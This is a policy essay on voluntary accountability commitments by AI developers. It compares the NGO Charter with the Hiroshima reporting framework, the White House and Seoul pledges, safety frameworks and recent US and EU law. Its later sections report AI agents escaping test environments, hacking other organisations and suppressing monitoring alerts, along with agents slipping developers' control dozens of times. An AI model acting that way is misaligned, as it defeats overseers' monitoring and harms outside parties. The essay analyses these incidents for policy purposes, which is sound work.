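The OECD publishes every report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true or adequate. In this respect the framework resembles the Charter before 2010, when members filled in forms that no outsider reviewed.

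The pilot rules required a new report at least every 12 months. The OECD could remove an organisation from its list of participants for missing that deadline or for acting inconsistently with its report. The second ground is weaker in practice, because staff do not check the substance of reports and would have to learn of a mismatch from someone else. The OECD may also have relaxed the yearly requirement. When it launched the final version, the OECD (2026) wrote that organisations were "invited to update their reports annually".

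### Who reported, and who came back

Thirteen companies had pledged to report by the launch in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All 13 did so that year, although Amazon's report appeared six months after the first deadline. Twelve other organisations also reported, bringing the 2025 total to 25. Another 35 reports had appeared in 2026 by 19 November. The names below come from the OECD's list.

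| Reported in | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 16 | Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, Microsoft, MGOIT, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS |
| 2025 only | 9 | ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital, West Lake |
| 2026 only | 19 | Artefact, By My Side Labs, Cognisant, Cohere, Criteo, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Felaris Global, Jus Mundi, Karavela, League, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, OpenText, RATP, SUHUL, Ubie, Zaion |

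(Google's place in the 2026 round is probable rather than certain.)

Of the organisations that reported in 2025, 64% reported again. The other nine had last reported at least a year earlier, though TELUS's report may also have covered TELUS Digital. The Charter seems to have kept a larger share of its first members, since eight of its eleven founders still belonged about nine years later. But staying a member is easier than writing another report, and some of the nine may only be late.

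More organisations reported under the framework in 2026, but the number of developers of well-known general-purpose models stayed at five. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2025, and Cohere took Amazon's place in 2026. The newcomers include the operator of the Paris metro and a marketplace for freelancers, and the returning organisations include a Korean private school.

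Meta, xAI and Mistral have never reported, although Mistral was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to use the new version. Only about 20 of those had published a report by 19 November, and Amazon and SoftBank were also among those that had not. The OECD had encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September, but reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will still count towards its next analysis, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot take part from China because it does not belong to any of the eligible groups of countries.

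Companies gave much the same reasons for reporting as Charter members had given Crack in 2014. The OECD paper *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Some wanted to show governments they were ready for regulation, and others to reassure business customers. Many said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to agree on terms and responsibilities.

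Like the Charter, the framework is also obscure. In a survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half of the 110 respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness elsewhere is probably lower. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could consider reports when they buy AI services, which would give companies the kind of reward that the Charter never offered.

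When researchers showed a draft scoring system for comparing companies to participants at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several strongly objected, out of concern that rankings would discourage companies from taking part. Rankings may have that effect, but a company with good practices gains little from reporting if readers cannot tell its report from a weak one. Bogen and colleagues found most answers in the first round too general to verify. Few included figures such as error rates, and most organisations did not clearly separate existing practices from plans. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny mainly referred readers to documents they had already published.

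### The US framework of June 2026

The American government's newest arrangement is formally voluntary and includes no known duty to report to the public. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final order ruled out any licensing requirement.

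OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to the Commerce Department for security testing before the order, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The administration reportedly finished the new framework in early August but did not publish it, and it is not publicly known who has joined or whether anyone has refused. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework.

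Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the arrangement works as licensing in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who can see its rules. Conner makes a fuller case in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, based on events that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. Conner concludes that companies now need the government's approval because they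 have seen what can happen without it.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in June. But Just Security published an argument that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That is a good reason to doubt that the order itself could compel anyone, but it is less reassuring about export controls, which the government already had and used against Anthropic within ten days of the order.

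Conner's argument is convincing as a description of June and July, when at least one company held back a product until officials were satisfied. It is less clear whether this has become a system. Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic in less than three weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile. Two cases and an unpublished document are not enough to show what would happen to a company that declined to take part. Either way, a developer's participation is little evidence of its willingness to sign something like the Charter, because a company that fears losing the right to sell its product is not really taking part voluntarily.

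### Why did AI developers sign so much faster?

AI developers moved faster than the NGOs, though their lead was smaller in reporting than in signing. The Charter's founders began discussing it in 2001 or 2002 and adopted it in 2006, whereas seven developers signed the White House commitments within months of the first public alarm about ChatGPT. The Charter's first reports were due 26 months after its adoption, and the first Hiroshima reports appeared about 15 months after the G7 adopted its code.

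AI developers probably signed so quickly mainly because governments asked them to. Nobody with authority over INGOs asked them to sign the Charter, so their leaders had to write it and persuade one another, whereas officials brought AI companies a text and a date for the announcement. The Hiroshima reports are a rough test of how much it matters who asks. Japan began the process during its G7 presidency in 2023, and nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 were Japanese, while none was French. When France held the presidency in 2026, it launched version 2.0 in Paris, and ten of that year's 19 newcomers were French. Local publicity may explain part of this, but French companies are unlikely to have become more interested in transparency that year by coincidence.

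The small number of companies helps to explain the coverage. A government can reach most of the leading developers with about ten invitations, and everyone notices who is missing. The Charter had to recruit from a far larger field, where few people noticed who was missing. But a concentrated industry does not guarantee wide membership. Apple, Amazon and Twitter stayed out of the Global Network Initiative for a decade, although a few firms dominated its industry too. No government was pressing those three companies to join.

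The threat of law matters most for the EU code, the most demanding of these commitments. Companies that offer models in Europe must meet the AI Act's requirements whether they sign or not, so signing mainly gives them a clearer way to comply. In 2023 American companies could also hope that voluntary promises would delay or soften legislation. Law is a weaker explanation for the Hiroshima reports, which do not count as compliance with any law.

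Vague promises are easy to make, which helps to explain which AI commitments companies accepted. But the Charter's promises were vague too, so vagueness cannot explain much of the difference between the two industries.

| Developer | White House | Seoul | EU code, August 2025 | Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2025 and 2026 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2025 |
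| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2026 |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | None, though pledged |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | None |

All nine developers in the table signed at Seoul, where they had months to write their own frameworks and faced no penalty. Six have published a Hiroshima report. The other three probably saw little to gain from reporting and nothing to lose by not reporting. Mistral's record fits this explanation. It signed the EU code, which could help it satisfy a regulator, but has not yet published the Hiroshima report it pledged. The work involved can hardly have deterred the three, since Anthropic met the requirement in ten pages and a Korean school did so in 14.

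## Have AI developers kept the commitments they signed?

AI developers have kept some of their commitments, especially those that help sell products or require little sacrifice. At the end of 2024, outsiders could confirm only about half of what 16 companies had promised the White House. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed at Seoul published a safety framework around the deadline, and the other eight do not seem to have done so since. By July 2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

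### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the eight commitments. For example, the promise on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) became three indicators: whether a company red-teamed its own models, whether it brought in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests covered every risk on the White House's list.

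A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and counted only documents from before the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The vague wording of the commitments was one of the main causes of disagreement.

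OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%. The average score was 53% in one version of the paper and 52% in another.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
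| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper gives two average scores for securing them because it is inconsistent about Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments. Palantir scores 0% in the text, which gives an average of 17%, and 100% in a chart, which gives an average of 23%. The same inconsistency probably explains most of the difference between 52% and 53%.

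The score for labelling is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of the companies with no models that produce audio or images. Without those 32 points, the overall average falls to about 50%.

### What a zero means

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence of what they did. For example, a company might protect its model weights well without describing how, and a detailed description could help thieves.

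Wang and colleagues still counted it as a failure when a company disclosed nothing, because the companies had made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also noted that at least one company had met each indicator on securing model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. This is a sensible rule for judging accountability, since the alternative would reward companies for publishing nothing, but it makes the scores an unreliable measure of what companies did.

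Another reason some scores are probably too low is that the commitments applied only to new models more powerful than existing ones. Several signatories mostly used other companies' models but still got zeros for not explaining how they secured weights. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a useful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

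These complications also rule out a direct comparison between the developers' 53% and the 37.5% that Traxler and colleagues found for Charter members. The 37.5% covers many items the INGOs had never promised to report, while the 53% covers only promises the developers had made, many of them about conduct. An INGO could also earn a point by explaining why an item did not apply, but a developer usually needed evidence that it had acted.

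### What the companies reported

The commitment on public reporting is the fairest test, because a company that promised to publish something and did not has broken its promise. The counts below come from Wang and colleagues' scores for each company.

| Promised information | Companies that published it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | 16 |
| Uses it is not suitable for | 15 |
| Its limitations | 12 |
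| Uses it is suitable for | 12 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Companies met 86% of the first four requirements but only 35% of the last three. They would have had to publish much of the information covered by the first four anyway, because customers need to know what a product does and companies want to limit their liability for misuse. The last three are closer to the White House's purpose in wanting the reports. Amazon, for example, disclosed that it had red-teamed its Nova models but did not publish the results. Only Anthropic met all seven requirements. OpenAI had a high overall score but missed the requirements on limitations and suitable uses.

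Some reports have come late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies had promised reports on "significant" new models, but the commitments did not define the word or set a deadline, so each company could argue that it had kept its promise even though people were using both models before they could read a report on them.

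Early signatories did better than later ones. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% across all 30 indicators, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence. They suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

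Signing early seems to have mattered less than being a large developer with safety teams and many outside critics. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced models, and their scores averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group.

### Disclosure from 2023 to 2026

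The Wang study scored companies only once, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, gives some idea of how disclosure has changed. It scores developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose where their training data came from, how they tested a model and who uses it. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, so a low score does not show that they broke a commitment. The figures below come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

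| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, searches for six |

The first two editions used the same indicators, but the researchers asked companies to send reports for the second. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. Some also set up internal procedures for answering the researchers' questions. The direct questions and published ranking thus led companies to disclose more within seven months, without any new commitment.

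The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Scores would probably have fallen even if companies had disclosed as much as before.

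There are still signs of a real decline. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, even though it sent the researchers a report both times. Companies also became less willing to take part. The researchers received reports from 14 of the 19 companies they contacted in 2024, but from only seven of 23 in 2025. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had all signed the White House commitments, declined. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy, a complaint likely familiar to Charter members.

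IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose far more than most do. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 edition all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Charter members behaved similarly, with 16 of the 18 reporting roughly the minimum.

Evidence from 2026 is more limited but points in the same direction. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what 13 developers publish about the effects of their models after release. It describes progress as uneven and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure that is not made public. The report draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

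The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had seven outside experts grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five of the nine answered its questionnaire. xAI did not, for the first time since the index's first edition.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The main promise from Seoul, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check. A few weeks after the deadline, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) as having frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft. The list included 10 of the 16 companies (63%) that had signed at the Seoul summit itself.

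Companies that missed the deadline seem to have stopped trying to comply. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same 12 companies with published policies. Six signatories had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection, the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. Unlike the UN Global Compact, the Seoul commitments have no procedure for removing companies that don't publish one.

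Existing frameworks are often too vague to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed all 12 frameworks, concludes that their wording makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%.

It is also hard to know how far companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented most of its policies and safeguards. The institute gives Meta the same rating and describes implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. But it acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report, which was also the weakness of the Charter's panel.

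### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have the safeguards for that level in place. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities.

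On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this promise. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic still commits to its existing safeguards, but the stronger security needed to stop governments from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry.

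Anthropic (2026) explained that the old policy had three problems. First, the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to prove they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards for more advanced models in place alone.

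Competition made these problems worse. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead with those models. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and its progress towards them.

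The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that the promise was conditional. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could mean an expensive delay.

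But Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding. They worry that rivals will weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports.

Anthropic does not appear to have trained a model in violation of the old promise. It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very difficult. Even so, the critics have the better argument about what such promises are worth, because outsiders gain little assurance from a commitment that a company can rewrite on its own when keeping it would become difficult. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of the policy since February.

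The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed at Seoul. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Anthropic has not announced that it is leaving the Seoul commitments. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken this promise.

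Anthropic is the best-documented case, but the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of them made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

### Did signing change what companies did?

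None of these studies can measure the effect of signing. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and had no scores from before July 2023. The best available evidence of an effect is the timing of particular changes.

The safety frameworks are the clearest case. METR's August 2024 comparison of existing policies covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 there were nine more, all from companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, still had no published framework in July 2026. Some of those nine companies might have written one eventually, but so many probably would not have done so in those months without a deadline. But the first three companies did not need the Seoul commitments to write theirs. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks within a few months of its own.

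Later improvements are harder to credit to the Seoul commitments, because California, New York and the EU have since begun to require similar documents. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached.

There is less evidence of changes to the models themselves. The best example comes from Anthropic, which says its old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the full set of safeguards into operation in May 2025. This is a company's account of its own conduct, but in the same post Anthropic admitted that other parts of the policy had not worked. The policy was also much more specific than the White House commitments, because it required a particular safeguard before the release of a model with a particular ability. Other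 companies have since introduced similar filters, so Anthropic might have built them anyway, though perhaps later.

Some information-sharing also began after companies promised it. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. None of the other 14 signatories got the point for sharing information with government. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about threats and dangerous abilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so, but according to the Future of Life Institute it did not disclose which companies had shared information or about what kinds of incident. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the agreement has made anyone safer.

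Other practices had started before anyone signed. Adobe launched an industry initiative for labelling the origin of digital content in 2019, four years before it promised the White House that it would work on the problem. Adobe earned full marks for labelling in the Wang study, but the commitment can hardly have been the reason it started this work.

Signing a commitment is a poor guide to how a company behaves. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, yet it received the lowest overall grade of the nine developers in the 2026 safety index, below Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had signed neither. The reviewers relied partly on their own judgment, and some grades were close. Signatories of the EU code did score slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 transparency index. But Wan and colleagues assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, two months before the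 code appeared, so much of that difference probably existed before anyone signed.

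## What would have to be different in a charter for AI developers?

A charter for AI developers would have to require more specific facts than the NGOs' Charter did, and some of them within days. Its reviewers would also need to see more than members' own reports. AI developers already have readers who can punish them, such as state attorneys general and the European Commission, while the NGOs mostly did not. Such readers make a report matter, but they also give a company good reason to admit as little as possible.

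### Where the precedent misleads

Low membership would probably matter less for a charter for AI developers than it did for the NGO Charter, since about ten members would be enough to cover most of the leading general-purpose models. But a small membership would make discipline harder than it was for the NGO Charter. Expelling one of that charter's 25 members would have reduced its membership by 4%. Expelling one member from a charter with eight would reduce membership by 12.5%, and might remove the company outsiders most wanted to hear from.

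AI developers' reports are also more likely to be read than the Charter's were. Staff at Charter members wondered whether anyone read theirs. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he cited findings that the company had published about its own models, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Rewards for an honest report are harder to find, since there is little sign that customers choose a model because its developer is candid.

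The precedent is too hopeful because AI developers are rivals. NGOs could share what they knew with little risk, since Amnesty lost nothing if Oxfam copied its whistleblowing system. An AI developer that explains how it guards its models may help a competitor or a thief. New York's new AI law makes some allowance for this risk by letting developers remove trade secrets and security details from their public reports if they justify the cuts and keep records, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the need for secrecy does not justify every omission. For example, a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the number of times that agents got out of a company's test environments.

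The possible harm is also much greater. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026)). At most, the Charter can be credited with helping members slowly improve their policies over several rounds of advice. Gradual improvement is useful when an organisation can learn from repeated mistakes, but much less so when the first mistake could be a disaster. The precedent therefore makes reporting look more protective than it would be for AI, although the danger also gives governments more reason to read the reports.

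A yearly report would go out of date quickly. The Charter's first reports, for 2007, were due in August 2008. On that timetable, a developer would not have to report an incident from July 2026 until August 2027, and that report would still be the latest one in July 2028. By then the developer would probably have replaced the models involved.

Models can also become more capable after training if a company lets them work longer on each question or gives them tools and memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that legal thresholds nevertheless depend on the computing power used to train a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a related objection to the EU AI Act, arguing that it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market. The Charter's yearly cycle relied on a similar assumption about NGOs, which was more reasonable for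 them but is too hopeful for AI developers.

### What the law already requires

California, New York and the EU have already made some of this reporting compulsory. The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
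| Public documents | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries where needed, for companies that follow the EU code |
| Reports to government | Risks from internal use every three months; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Serious incidents within 72 hours | A report on each model's risks, for companies that follow the EU code |
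| Penalty | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of yearly sales |

California's thresholds and incident deadlines come from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The penalties come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

SB 53 also requires developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any changes within 30 days. Developers may not lie about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks (AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). A company can still choose what to promise, but it now faces a penalty for falsely claiming to have kept its promises. The law also extends protections for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB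 53*. A separate California law requires developers to describe their training data on their websites (California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the largest developers it covers must follow their frameworks as well as publish them, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*), and in November she announced a unit to do so (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

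The federal government might still override state laws. An executive order of December 2025 announced a national policy of light regulation, and in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

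Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by early December. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws without one (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

### What a charter would add

A charter that asked only for a safety framework and a report on each model would add little for the largest American developers. A charter's main use would be to have companies publish what the law lets them tell governments in private. New York, for example, exempts incident reports from its public-records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would give regulators more information without making the reports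 public. New York's oversight office is supposed to publish a yearly report on its findings, which may give the public some of this information.

A charter could also cover less serious incidents. New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. That part of the definition would not cover an agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, though another part might. Near misses of this kind are often the most useful incidents to report, because they are more common and can be reported before anyone dies.

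Developers that these laws don't cover could also join. If Congress blocked the state laws, charter members would still have promised to report, but they could resign, so a charter would be a poor substitute for those laws.

### The cost of candour

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. These inquiries are the AI Act's first enforcement test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and they could fail because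 the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests.

A company's lawyers could easily conclude from this that it should publish less. Bonta used OpenAI's October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper on how more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had never looked for these problems, or had kept quiet about them, would have given him less to quote. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major lab had identified. If OpenAI is right, companies that disclosed nothing have so far fared better.

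But the lawsuit is mainly about what OpenAI did and what it had promised. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were secure, ignored or missed signs that they were not, and broke its own internal policies. The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. On this theory, reassuring the public is at least as risky as admitting a problem.

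OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the July incident secret. By its own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the company its agents had hacked. A simple rule describes the choice. If disclosure costs a company *D*, discovery after a period of silence costs *C*, and *q* is the chance of discovery, the company saves money by disclosing when:

*D* < *q* × *C*

Suppose disclosure would cost $40 million and exposure after a cover-up would cost $200 million. The company should disclose if it thinks the chance of discovery, *q*, is above 20%. *q* is close to 100% when the victim already knows, but it may be close to zero for a worrying result in an internal test unless an employee speaks out. Oxfam's managers seem to have underestimated either *q* or the cost of exposure, *C*, in 2011.

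The complaint suggests that companies leave out a lot when they decide for themselves what to report. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and "lost control" may cover some trivial events. If the number is right, it is a figure that a charter should require developers to report without an investigation.

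Disclosure worked, in that a public authority acted on it within four months, whereas the public waited about seven years to learn about Haiti. But that response probably also deters developers from voluntarily reporting problems that outsiders wouldn't otherwise discover. OpenAI kept publishing awkward findings after July, but those reports came before the lawsuit, so what it publishes in 2027 will be better evidence of whether developers are deterred.

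Legislators could reduce the deterrent by making every developer report the same things, so that candid companies no longer stand out. They could also protect the act of reporting. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar rule for AI developers should protect only the report, leaving the company liable for the harm and for any false assurances it gave. Even this limited protection would deprive prosecutors and victims of some evidence. A private charter could not grant it.

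### What members must report

Most Charter members reported little beyond the minimum, which suggests that a charter's required items matter more than its principles. AI developers also seem to report little beyond the minimum when they can.

A charter's minimum should therefore consist of items that an outsider can count or check:

- the number of times agents got out of a test environment, with a shared definition and the number still under investigation
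- the results of safety tests on each major model, including tests it failed
- every safety promise the company changed that year, with the old wording beside the new
- models in use inside the company that it has not released, and who assessed their risks

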